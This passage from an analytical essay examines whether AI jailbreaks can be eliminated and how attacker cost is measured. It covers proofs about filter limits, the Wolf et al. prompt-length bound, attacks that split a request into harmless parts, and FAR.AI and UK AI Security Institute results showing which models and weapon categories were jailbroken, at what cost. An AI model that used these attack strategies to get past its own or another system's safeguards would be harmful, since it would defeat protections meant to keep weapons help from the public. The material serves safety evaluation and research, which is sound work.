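In Anthropic's case, the dates don't support the charge that developers wrote a new test after failing the old one. Anthropic first released a model under its ASL-3 protections about seven months after it dropped the requirement that experts fail. Critics can still suspect that it expected to fail, but the policy documents can't settle a claim about its motives.

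Another criticism is that developers can now call almost any result progress. This is fair to OpenAI's goal for its Atlas browser, which had no figure attached. It is less fair to attacker cost as a measure, provided that someone other than the developer does the measuring. FAR.AI found hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for the two weakest models it tested and put the cost of breaking each model at under $300, a result that a developer could not credibly call progress. Narayanan and Kapoor, whose essay supports the case for a correction, also wanted outsiders to lead red-teaming. They pointed out that a developer that discovers how to misuse its own model, and can't prevent it, has to admit to knowingly releasing a dangerous product, which gives it a reason not to look.

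If independent tests with a fixed method showed attackers' costs rising year after year, including for the kinds of harm that developers dropped from their policies, the critics would have to concede that developers had retreated only in their wording and that protection had improved. They could still complain that companies had set their own standard.

### The case that the bar is still too low

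Suppose a thousand people try to get harmful help from a model and the safeguards stop 99 percent of them. The ten who succeed do little harm if they only learn who committed the murder in a detective novel, but the safeguards have failed if each of the ten can now start an epidemic.

People who think that developers have corrected their goal accept much of this. *Is 99% Enough?* ends by suggesting that perhaps nobody should use a language model where failure would be intolerable. Goertzel thinks that software is relatively forgiving, because defenders can detect a breach and repair the flaw, often with the same AI that found it. Biological weapons are different because nobody can patch a pathogen after its release and an attacker has to succeed only once. He concedes that neither open nor closed models offer an easy answer to this threat.

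Other fields also expect far more than 99 percent. Khlaaf and Myers West reproduce a scale of Safety Integrity Levels, which engineers use to grade protective systems. At the lowest of the four levels, a system fails between 1 and 10 of every 100 times it is needed, and at the highest, between 1 and 10 of every 100,000. A safeguard that works 99 percent of the time is on the border between the two lowest levels. Anthropic's early classifiers, which let through 4.4 percent of a set of machine-generated jailbreaks, would be at the lowest. Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, dismissed products that claim to stop 95 percent of prompt injections, because in web security 95 percent is "very much a failing grade".

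These comparisons are rough. Safety Integrity Levels don't account for an attacker who searches for the one case in which the equipment fails and then repeats it, so the comparisons probably make the classifiers look more reliable than they are. But a classifier is only one of several safeguards, and the overall risk depends on how often they all fail together.

The usual remedy is to restrict the most dangerous models to vetted users, or not to release them. This is supported by another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, that designers should refuse access by default and list who may have it, rather than allow it by default and list what to block. A mistake in a list of permitted users tends to keep out someone who should get in, who will then complain, whereas a mistake in a list of blocked requests tends to let an attacker through, and nobody may notice. Safety classifiers take the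 second approach, since they allow whatever they don't recognize as dangerous.

Anthropic has used both methods. According to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5*, it released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards while giving vetted cybersecurity researchers Mythos 5, a version without them. Those who want a higher bar would approve of the vetting but object that if Fable 5's safeguards fail, the public has a model similar to Mythos 5. They could make a similar objection to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Anthropic had not determined that the model needed ASL-3 protections but could not rule it out, so it added them as a precaution and acknowledged that they would "almost certainly not be perfect".

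A good reply to this position is that "one success" can mean a successful jailbreak or a successful attack, which are very different. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that information on creating pathogens was already online, and that the hard parts were obtaining materials, growing the organism without killing it or infecting oneself, and spreading it. If they are right, most people who jailbreak a model for this purpose will still fail to carry out an attack. But they were describing the models of early 2024, and a later model that can guide someone through laboratory problems might make some of these steps easier.

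Goertzel replies that withholding a model works only if attackers can't get the same help elsewhere. If a comparable open-weight model exists, they will use that, and the restriction mainly deprives defenders of a useful tool. This argument is persuasive for software, where defenders gain as much as attackers, but much less so for biological weapons.

Those who want a higher bar would therefore have to concede the point if the model's uplift proved small or if equally capable models were freely available. The lack of a catastrophe so far would not be enough, because even if the chance of one were 45 percent a year, there would be a 1 in 20 chance of five years passing without one.

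### Where the three views part

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact: whether developers can eliminate jailbreaks, whether attackers' costs have risen, whether layering safeguards adds protection, and whether the added cost lasts long enough to stop anyone.

Even people who see the change as a correction disagree about whether jailbreaks can be eliminated. *Is 99% Enough?* treats elimination as impossible, while Narayanan and Kapoor thought that developers might fix jailbreaks. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument about the limits of filters. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes the argument as showing that such systems can never be completely safe. If elimination is impossible, developers were right not to promise it. That would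 also strengthen the case for withholding models whose misuse could be catastrophic, since no future safeguard would make their release entirely safe.

The dispute between correction and retreat depends mostly on how much harder attacks have become. If they are much harder, the new goal has produced real protection, whatever the companies' motives for adopting it. Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, seems to have changed his mind on this. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, an episode of the podcast Cognitive Revolution, says he was until recently fairly pessimistic about building effective defenses against catastrophic misuse. FAR.AI has since failed to find a universal jailbreak for two leading models. Whether such results show that attacks have become harder in general depends on who is attacking, with what tools and for which kinds of harm.

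Using several layers of safeguards could address the complaint that 99 percent is too low. If two safeguards each stop 99 percent of attacks and their failures are independent, only 1 attack in 10,000 gets past both, which would reach the border of the highest Safety Integrity Level. If both fail on the same attacks, 1 in 100 still gets through. Those who see the change as a correction are counting on a rate closer to 1 in 10,000.

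Finally, making a model hard to jailbreak protects the public only if it stays hard and attackers can't turn to an easier target. FAR.AI expects an attacker who fails against one model to try several others, so the weakest model they can access may matter more than the strongest. Bans and monitoring may deter people, but Narayanan and Kapoor complained in 2024 that developers disclosed too little for anyone to know how well these measures worked.

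Answering all four questions would not settle Starr's question of how much risk is acceptable. Two people could agree that a model's safeguards leave a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe each year and still disagree about whether the company should release the model, or whether the company should be the one to decide.

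## Whether jailbreaks can be eliminated at all

Developers were right not to promise perfect resistance to jailbreaks if it is impossible, but if it is only difficult, they have chosen an easier goal and should have to defend that choice. Since 2023, several groups of researchers have published mathematical results on whether it is possible. Most rule out one kind of perfect safeguard under particular assumptions, but none proves that an attacker can jailbreak every useful model.

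### Filters that are weaker than the model

The argument that Quanta Magazine described in December 2025 is about filters such as safety classifiers. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved that a filter that runs much faster than the model and has no access to the model's internal workings can't always block the prompts that lead to harmful answers while letting innocent ones through.

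Suppose the publisher of detective novels hires a clerk to check readers' letters before an expert answers them. The clerk has ten seconds for each letter and the expert has an hour. If a letter takes half an hour to understand, the clerk can't tell what it asks, but the expert can still answer it. Rejecting every strange-looking letter wouldn't solve this, because the proof covers letters that look just like ordinary ones to anyone with only ten seconds.

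The proof assumes that there are many different innocent prompts and that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers widely believe. Nobody can solve a time-lock puzzle in less than a set amount of computing time. A developer could escape the result by giving the filter as much computing time as the model. The paper argues that a filter that powerful could replace the model, and that someone would then have to make the filter safe. This is a good argument about the cost of a stronger filter, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

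The proof also shows only that some models have this weakness. It uses a model designed for the purpose, and the paper accepts that this model's behavior may be "contrived". The result refutes the claim that a fast filter can make every model safe, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT or Claude is such a model. The paper points out that weaknesses in cryptography have often seemed artificial until someone exploited them, as when a thief stole more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

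Quanta Magazine reports that in October 2025 Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues exploited the same gap in power to get forbidden answers from real products, including Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. This shows that those products' filters were too weak, but developers might still have been able to afford stronger ones.

Ball and colleagues had in mind someone guarding a model they don't trust and can't look inside. Anthropic and OpenAI train their own models, so they can examine a model's internal state after it has interpreted a prompt. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* found that this state predicts refusals very well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of such methods, contrasts them with filters, which leave the model's own behavior unchanged. Nobody has proved that reading a model's internal state would catch every attack, but the theorem doesn't rule it out. Quanta's headline,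 that AI protections "will always have holes", is therefore too broad.

Ball and colleagues proved a second theorem about filters that check the model's answers, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. It assumes that neither the filter nor the model can look up whether an answer is harmful. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) explains that the proof needs this assumption because a program that could compute the harm would itself be a filter. The theorem therefore matters most where harm is hard to recognize. The authors' example is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers, which is much harder to spot than plain instructions for making a known weapon.

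In an earlier paper, *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) reached a more sweeping conclusion about checking answers. They argued that if a user has a private code in which any harmless text could stand for a harmful one, a filter that sees only the answer must block everything or nothing. They acknowledge that this doesn't apply to a filter that also sees the prompt. They also used Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science, to argue that no filter can correctly judge what every possible program will do. Strictly, the theorem covers only idealized computers with unlimited memory, but the practical version is still hard, as antivirus companies know.

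Two papers from 2026 extend the case against filters. *The Defense Trilemma* proves that a filter wrapped around a model cannot remove every failure if the filter is continuous and preserves the model's usefulness. Continuous roughly means that the filter treats similar prompts similarly, so the proof does not cover a filter that blocks one prompt and passes a nearly identical one. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* reports experiments with filters that could query the model only a limited number of times per prompt. The filters reduced the rate of harmful answers, but none brought it to zero.

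### Behavior that training makes rare

Without a filter, a model's resistance to jailbreaks depends entirely on how the developer has trained it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023) that if training makes a bad behavior rare without removing it, some prompt will bring it back.

They treat the model as a mixture of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part:

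P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is the badly behaved part and α is its initial share of the mixture. For example, the publisher's model might be a mixture of a discreet critic and a gossip who reveals every ending, with the gossip's share at one in a million. The model continues whatever text it receives. If a sentence in the prompt is ten times as likely to appear in the gossip's writing as in the critic's, it multiplies the gossip's odds by ten. After six such sentences the odds are even, and after eight they are 100 to 1 in the gossip's favor.

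In general, if each sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, then after L sentences they are about αe^(βL). Wolf and colleagues showed that a prompt of this many sentences is enough:

L = (1/β)(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

ε is how much better the model may still behave than the badly behaved part. A smaller α makes L larger, but L is finite unless α is zero.

Under the formula, the attacker's effort is a natural measure of safety, because better training lengthens the prompt that is guaranteed to work, though only slowly. For the Llama models and behaviors they studied, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20. With ε at 0.1, the formula gives a prompt of between one and seven sentences. Making the behavior a million times rarer would add fewer than three sentences.

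Other defenses lengthen the prompt by different amounts. If the developer starts every conversation with a fixed instruction to behave well, the guaranteed length grows roughly in proportion to the instruction's length. If the model instead writes n answers and the developer's software picks the best-behaved one, the guaranteed length grows by only (log n)/β. At β = 5, writing 100 answers to every request would add less than one sentence and require about 100 times as much computing.

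The number of sentences in a prompt doesn't measure how much work an attacker must do, however. Anyone can type seven sentences in a minute, but finding the right seven might take months. The proof draws them from the badly behaved part of the model, which an attacker can't query separately. The formula gives a length at which some prompt is sure to work, but much shorter ones may exist.

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B, using a second model as a stand-in for the badly behaved part. About three sentences were enough to change Llama's behavior. They tested disagreeableness and hostility to immigration, which require no expertise. Their theorem also measures behavior only in the next sentence the model writes. Someone trying to build a weapon needs long, accurate technical answers, and the proof does not show that a prompt of the same length would produce those.

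The theorem also depends on the two parts of the mixture staying distinguishable no matter how long the prompt gets. According to the paper, this description of a model needs further investigation. Even if it is accurate, the theorem doesn't cover models with a strict limit on prompt length or models behind a classifier, and a developer can add either safeguard.

### Harmless answers that add up

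A reader who wants to know who the murderer is could ask the publisher's model who had a key to the library, who was out of the house at nine and who is left-handed. Any study guide would answer these questions. If she asks them in separate conversations and knows how the clues fit together, she can work out who did it even though the model never identifies the murderer.

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that filters mostly cannot stop an attacker who splits a forbidden request into harmless parts, because each filter checks a single exchange and every exchange is acceptable. A stricter filter would have to block the harmless parts too. In the extreme case, a model that can write the letters of the alphabet can supply the parts of any forbidden text.

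The alphabet example also shows the limit of the argument, which the paper recognizes. A user who knows which letters to ask for, and in what order, already knows the text and gains nothing from the model. The danger depends on how much of the work lies in obtaining the parts and how much in knowing how to combine them. The paper concludes that the risk has to be assessed case by case.

Strictly speaking, the reader has not jailbroken the model, since it gave only answers it was meant to give. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) made this distinction and tested it. The study used multiple-choice biology questions as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and used one AI model to try to extract the answers from another. Using only innocent-looking questions extracted about twice as much information as a standard jailbreak, and set off the safety filter less than a third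 as often.

Like Narayanan and Kapoor's phishing example, this is a reason to doubt that eliminating jailbreaks would prevent misuse, but it isn't evidence that developers can't eliminate them. The 2023 paper recommends treating the problem as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users.

### The argument from Gödel

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no finite set of rules can prove every mathematical truth. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) tried to extend this result to the rules that govern an AI model. NIST, where Vassilev works, announced the journal version in June 2026. According to NIST's *Mathematical Proof Supports Transition to a Continuous-Monitor-and-Update Security Model for AI Systems*, he proved that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

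The proof in the 2025 preprint does not support such a broad conclusion. It shows that a program that checks statements about forbidden prompts will fail to verify some true ones. But the statement it uses is that every algorithm that outputs a certain prompt is longer than some number n, and a filter can work without this information. The publisher's clerk can see that a letter asks for the murderer's name without knowing the length of the shortest program that would print the letter.

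A filter that blocks every prompt is also a counterexample to the broad conclusion, because it lets no attack through. Real models accept only prompts of limited length, so a complete list of the forbidden ones exists in principle. Nobody could compile it because, as Vassilev notes, there are too many possible prompts to test. The obstacle is the amount of testing required, which is clear without Gödel's theorem.

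Vassilev's practical advice is sound even if the proof isn't. He wants developers to search constantly for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He told NIST that the aim is for "the cost of finding new exploits" to exceed attackers' resources, and developers now describe their goal in similar terms. But none of these proofs establishes how much time or money an attack must take, so we can't use them to judge whether developers can reach that goal. A theorem that some jailbreak exists would hold whether finding one took ten minutes or a thousand years.

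### Safety at a given level of usefulness

The important question is whether a model can be perfectly safe and still useful. *SoK* (2026), a survey, lists two existing defenses that stopped every attack in tests but also refused every harmless request.

*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (2026) gives a proof that safety and usefulness conflict. The proof treats a model's response as an analytic function of its input, which is a very smooth kind of function. If two analytic functions agree throughout a small region, they agree everywhere. So if a model responds to harmful requests exactly as safety requires, that also determines its responses to harmless requests, and in general those won't be exactly what usefulness requires.

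The word "exactly" limits what this result means in practice. The function x²⁰ is analytic and isn't zero everywhere, so it can't be zero throughout any interval. But it is below one millionth for every x between −0.5 and 0.5, and above a million at x = 2. A model could likewise come extremely close to both requirements without meeting either exactly.

In a 2024 paper, Glukhov and colleagues showed how limiting leaks of forbidden information can make a system less useful. They set a limit on how much of this information an answer may reveal on average, and considered a system that meets the limit by sometimes returning a blank. If the most revealing answer could give away ten times the permitted amount, the system must return a blank nine times out of ten, and honest users lose nine-tenths of the benefit. The limit also has to cover repeated questions. If the leaks from separate conversations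 add up, a limit on the total from 100 questions allows each answer to reveal only a hundredth of that total.

They also proved a bound for any system that keeps to such a limit. Honest users can still get a lot from it if what they want to know differs enough from what attackers want to know. If the publisher hides the murderer's name, this barely affects a reader who asks about the author's childhood, but it hinders a student writing about how the author planted the clues. Similarly, blocking questions about making a particular nerve agent would affect honest users less than blocking questions about how viruses spread, which doctors and researchers also ask.

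Researchers have also proved some results in the defender's favor. SmoothLLM, a defense that randomly changes characters in a prompt and combines the model's responses, came with the first formal guarantee against jailbreaks. According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), that guarantee assumed that an attack always fails once enough characters have changed, which is rarely true in practice. For the attacks the paper examined, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, without dropping abruptly to zero. The paper therefore offers a guarantee about the probability that the defense works, based on known attacks.

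The mathematics supports the claim that a cheap filter around a model will never be perfect, but it gives less support to the claim that nothing better is possible. Developers could spend more on filters, make more use of a model's internal state, or accept more refusals on a few dangerous subjects. Each option costs money or makes the model less useful, so rejecting them is a choice, though it may be a reasonable one.

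### Removing the knowledge

Most of these results assume that the model has learned something its developer wants to keep from users. Vassilev limits his to systems that contain undesirable information, and Wolf and colleagues' guarantee doesn't hold if the bad behavior has no share in the mixture. A developer could therefore try to leave dangerous material out of the training data, or to remove it from a trained model, which researchers call unlearning.

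Ordinary safety training tends to suppress dangerous knowledge without removing it, so a jailbreak can bring it back. If the knowledge were gone, a prompt might still get the model to answer but couldn't make the answers correct. Removing the knowledge could also protect open-weight models, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that any user can take off their filters.

It is hard to decide what to remove from the training data and then find all of it. Quanta Magazine calls retraining on carefully chosen data "challenging, at best", because developers train models on nearly the whole internet. Even if the publisher trained its model on novels without their final chapters, a model that reasons well could still work out the murderer from the clues, and a reader could paste in the missing chapter. The model would also be worse at answering students' legitimate questions about how the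 ending works.

Removing a dangerous recipe from a model barely affects honest users, but a capable model may be able to reconstruct the recipe from the general science behind it or find it with a search tool. Removing the science as well would make the model useless to many biologists and chemists. In cybersecurity there may be little to remove, because a model uses the same programming skill to find flaws in software and to repair them.

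## How attacker cost is measured, and whether it has risen

The proofs don't establish how much effort a jailbreak takes, but testers have measured it in hours of expert work, in dollars, and as a ratio between a protected model and an unprotected one. Their results give good reason to think that some companies' models have become much harder to jailbreak, especially for help with biological weapons. But each measurement applies to a particular attacker, and a different attacker can need much more or less time or money.

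### Hours of expert work

Davies reported that the time his team needed to jailbreak a model had risen from about 10 minutes to over seven hours. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes the two tests he was comparing in more detail. In both, an expert looked for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. The expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness to jailbreak the older model, but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. The two attacks worked about equally well, so the roughly 40-fold difference reflects the effort needed for a similar result. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer than seven hours.

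This is the clearest evidence that attackers' costs have risen, but it comes from only two models, and the institute doesn't say whether the same company made both. Safeguards differ a great deal between companies. Davies said his team took about 30 minutes to jailbreak some of the latest models and about five hours to jailbreak others. If the older model came from a company with weak safeguards and the newer one from a company with strong safeguards, part of the 40-fold difference may reflect the choice of companies rather than a rise over time.

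The kind of request matters even more. Jailbreaking the same model took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests. The UK AI Security Institute gives two reasons for such gaps. Developers design some safeguards, such as separate monitoring models, for a single category of request. They can also block a category more easily if few people ask about it for innocent reasons. The institute found uneven coverage even within one category, and models answered some malicious requests without any jailbreak.

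Open-weight models have improved least, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't fix copies already downloaded. According to a summary published with Davies's talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Davies gave no figure in the talk and said only that there had been "much, much less progress" on open-weight models.

The weak correlation Davies reported between capability and resistance (R² = 0.097) comes from a different kind of test, a public competition run by the institute and Gray Swan in which people attacked AI agents. The institute compared each model's average resistance to a selection of those attacks with its score on GPQA, a benchmark of general capability. More capable models did only slightly better. The institute adds that a more capable model may be easier to attack if its developer doesn't improve the monitoring model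 to match.

Davies calls time a "pretty rough metric", and it could mislead in either direction. His team had gained six months of experience by the second test, so an attacker whose skills had stayed the same would probably have needed more than seven hours. The team also has expertise that few criminals have. But its hours measure only the time needed to find a jailbreak, and copying one may take much less.

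The institute's experts have so far found a universal jailbreak in every system they have tested, and the answers they extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. The hours they spent therefore show how long safeguards delayed a skilled attacker.

### Dollars per jailbreak

Money is easier to compare between teams than an expert's time. If one test of an attack costs $2 and has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker will need 100 tests on average, at a total cost of $200. Luck makes a large difference. About half of such attackers will succeed within 69 tests, for $138 or less, while one in 20 will still not have succeeded after 298.

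If every test fails, the tester can calculate only a lower bound on the expected cost. After 1,500 failures, the chance of success could be zero or just small. If it were 0.2 percent per test, 1,500 straight failures would happen only about 5 percent of the time (0.998¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The tester can therefore be 95 percent confident that the chance is below about 0.2 percent, which at $2 per test puts the expected cost above $1,000. The true cost could be $1,001 or $1 million, or no amount of money might be enough. More failed tests would raise the lower bound without making the model any safer.

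Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Security Leaderboard* how FAR.AI reached its dollar figures. They collected 67 jailbreaking techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, which an attacker could combine in more than 100 million ways. They then tested 1,500 combinations against each model, choosing 1,000 at random and having one experienced red-teamer choose the other 500.

The combinations had to get help with five subjects: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. To save money, the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per subject. If it worked on at least half, they tried it on 24 more. If it worked on at least half of those, they tried it on the full set of 72. A combination counted as universal if it worked on at least 54 of the 72.

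The random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5, at an average cost of about $58 each, and 18 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about $278 each. It found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the $14,200 figure for those models is a lower bound. These averages count any jailbreak that works in at least one subject. An attacker usually has a particular subject in mind, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost for each subject.

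| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | Above $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | Above $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 | Above $14,200 |

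The estimates in the table assume a frugal attacker who takes the combinations in random order. This attacker tries each one on eight requests, drops it if it works on fewer than four, and tests the survivors on about a hundred requests, stopping at the first that proves universal. The expected cost is roughly:

cost = price per test × tests per combination × combinations tried before one works

Suppose a test costs 10 cents, 5 percent of combinations pass the first check, and one combination in 50 is universal. If the first check uses 8 requests and the full check uses 103, each combination takes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 tests. The attacker goes through 50 combinations on average, so the expected cost is 12.75 × 50 × $0.10, or about $64. An attacker who skipped the first check would use 103 tests on each combination and spend an average of $515. Timm and colleagues also raise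 the estimate if the successful combinations closely resemble one another, because ten versions of one idea give an attacker fewer separate chances than ten different ideas.

For the real models, skipping the first check raises the estimated attacker cost from $102 to $719 for Grok 4.5 on chemical weapons, and from $581 to about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro on cyberattacks. The dollar figures therefore depend heavily on how efficiently the attacker works. The ranking of the models is more reliable because it stayed the same under all the settings the researchers tried.

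The price per test covers only the fee for using the model, not the attacker's labor or any accounts lost to bans. The calculation also assumes that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. For attackers without it, Timm and colleagues offer the figures as a relative comparison, not as absolute prices. Because the fee is part of the formula, a developer could double the estimated cost of jailbreaking its model by doubling what it charges.

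Skilled attackers need far fewer attempts to find a jailbreak. Of the red-teamer's 500 combinations, 385 (77 percent) were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 231 (46 percent) were for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 6.3 percent and 1.8 percent of the random combinations. Someone with the same experience would need one or two attempts to jailbreak Grok 4.5, while a random search needs about 16. But the red-teamer and the random search did best on the same models and subjects, with a rank correlation of 0.93. A random search is therefore a good way to find the weakest safeguards, though it greatly overstates how many attempts a skilled attacker would need.

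The red-teamer found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol either. This is a good result for both companies, but many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. If 1,000 randomly chosen combinations all fail, as many as 0.3 percent of combinations could still work, which is 300,000 out of 100 million. The lower bound on attacker cost is $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok 4.5 on biological weapons, so it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally hard to jailbreak.

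### Cost per success

Dollar figures are less useful for small models that researchers run on their own computers. Miah, Anika and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, used a ratio instead. TRACE trains a model to consider where a whole conversation is heading before it answers. To measure how much harder this makes an attack, they defined the cost of a successful jailbreak as

c = b / ASR

where b is the attacker's average effort per harmful request and ASR is the attack success rate. They divided the protected model's cost by the unprotected model's to get a Defense Robustness Index (DRI):

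DRI = c(protected) / c(unprotected)

Suppose attacks on an unprotected model take an average of four messages and succeed 80 percent of the time. An attacker then needs an average of five messages per success (4 ÷ 0.8). If attacks on the protected model take 10 messages and succeed 20 percent of the time, the attacker needs 50 messages per success, and the index is 50 ÷ 5, or 10. The index rises more than the success rate falls, which is fourfold, because each attack also takes 2.5 times as many messages.

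Miah and colleagues tested TRACE on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, against seven automated attacks that unfold over a conversation. The average attack success rate fell from 74.9 to 14.5 percent, and the cost per success rose 3.1-fold to 122-fold, depending on the attack. The model gave full answers to 93 percent of sensitive but harmless questions, the same share as before. With the defense that had the next-lowest attack success rate, it fully answered only 53 percent, so some of that defense's protection came from overrefusal.

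The 122-fold figure depends on only two successes, because the attack worked on 1.7 percent of 120 harmful requests. At an earlier stage of training, it had worked on three requests and the index was 83, so one more success reduced the index by almost a third. Estimates of cost become unstable when a defense works well, because so few successes are left to count.

A high ratio also doesn't mean a high cost. If jailbreaking the unprotected model took a minute, a 122-fold increase would raise that to about two hours. The units also differ between attacks. Miah and colleagues counted messages for some, separate attempts for others and rounds of revision for the rest, so an index of 12 for one attack and 5 for another doesn't show which attack costs more. The index is best for comparing defenses against the same attack on the same model.

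The results also show that TRACE's protection depends heavily on how many attempts the attacker makes. Against an automated attack that used a single prompt at a time, TRACE cut the share of harmful requests that succeeded within three attempts from 67.5 to 11.7 percent, but 38.3 percent still succeeded within ten attempts.

### Who decides that an attack worked

To calculate a success rate or a cost, testers must decide which attacks worked. They usually have too many answers for people to read, so they use a program or another AI model as a judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, showed how much the choice of judge can matter. They tried eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the answers in three ways. One attack ranked first, with a success rate of 96.0 percent, when the judge only checked for phrases typical of a refusal, but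 last, with 2.7 percent, when an AI model judged how specific and convincing the answers were. Many of its "successes" were harmless. For example, 31 of the 50 answers from one model merely restated the request.

Nguyen and colleagues also reversed the ranking of two other attacks by changing how each could search for a working prompt and how many answers it could collect. One attack led the other by 32 percentage points under the first settings and trailed it by 50 under the second. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports the number of attempts and how answers were judged.

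More careful judges still make mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six automated judges with human verdicts on two sets of answers. On the first, the best judge wrongly counted 5.8 percent of the failed attacks as successes. The second set left out refusals, so it contained more answers that were hard to classify. On that set, about 35 percent of the answers that one widely used judge counted as successful jailbreaks were failures according to the human verdicts.

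These errors matter most for the best-protected models. Suppose an attack works 1 percent of the time, and the judge counts every success but also counts 5.8 percent of failures as successes. The measured success rate would be about 6.7 percent, and the estimated cost per success would be about 15 percent of the true cost.

FAR.AI's method largely avoids this problem, because a few false alarms can't make an attack appear to work on 54 requests out of 72. It is more vulnerable to missed successes. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels for 600 answers and found that it counted 2.3 percent of the failures as successes but missed 23.6 percent of the successes. In biology it missed a third. If it missed a third of each attack's successes, an attack that worked on all 72 biology requests would appear to work on only 48, and FAR.AI would not count it as universal.

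The misses can't be spread that evenly. The judge also missed 27 percent of the successes for explosives. If those misses were spread evenly, even a perfect attack would score just below the bar, yet the search found universal jailbreaks in that subject. The lack of biological jailbreaks in the table may still partly reflect the judge's misses. There is better evidence that biology is well protected from the UK institute, which used its own experts and a different method and also found biology much harder to jailbreak than other subjects.

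FAR.AI's judge did not check whether the answers were correct, and the institute warns that a model's compliance doesn't show whether its answers are accurate or usable by a novice. Earlier research found that jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work suggesting that this effect disappears in more capable models. If so, an attacker who jailbreaks a leading model gets nearly all of the model's ability.

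### Why two testers disagreed about the same models

FAR.AI tried its 1,500 combinations on GPT-5.5 and found no universal jailbreak. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the UK institute's experts needed six hours to find one that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request in their test, and the institute did not verify OpenAI's final fix.

The same thing seems to have happened with GPT-5.6 Sol. Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a security vendor's post, describes the relevant part of OpenAI's system card, the company's report on its safety tests. By that account, the institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks such as searching for software flaws, and seemed to leave the model's hacking ability intact.

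The dates may explain part of the disagreement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), dated July 9, confirms that the institute had access to the model before its release. Penligent reports that OpenAI reproduced the attacks and took measures against them. FAR.AI tested the model in the week of July 13, so the jailbreaks the institute had found may no longer have worked.

A more important difference is that the institute's experts could adapt their attacks to the model's answers, while FAR.AI excluded all attacks that do this, including a method that Davies and colleagues published in 2026. Timm and colleagues left these attacks out because they cost much more to run, but note that they can be particularly effective against the best-protected models. The institute's experts also had grey-box access, which generally means that they knew more about the system than an ordinary user would, while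 FAR.AI used the same interface as any paying customer. FAR.AI scored written answers, while the institute tested whether the model would carry out long tasks.

Both results can therefore be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol may resist almost any combination of well-known techniques, while a specialist may still be able to jailbreak it within a day. FAR.AI presents its test as a minimum standard and warns that passing it does not guarantee security.

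The comparison also shows that an attacker could spend less than the $14,200 bound. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200. Few people have the necessary skill, so a criminal might have to pay far more or fail to hire anyone. But an attacker who can find such an expert would probably pay less than the price of a random search.

### Whether the cost has risen

To find out whether jailbreaking has become harder, testers would ideally use the same attacks, requests and definition of success on an older model and its successor. FAR.AI did this with Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5. The newer model was harder to jailbreak in only one of the five subjects tested, biological weapons, where the red-teamer's combinations included 10 universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5. In the other four subjects, Grok 4.5 had a similar number or more, and the random search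 found more universal jailbreaks overall on Grok 4.5 than on Grok 4.3.

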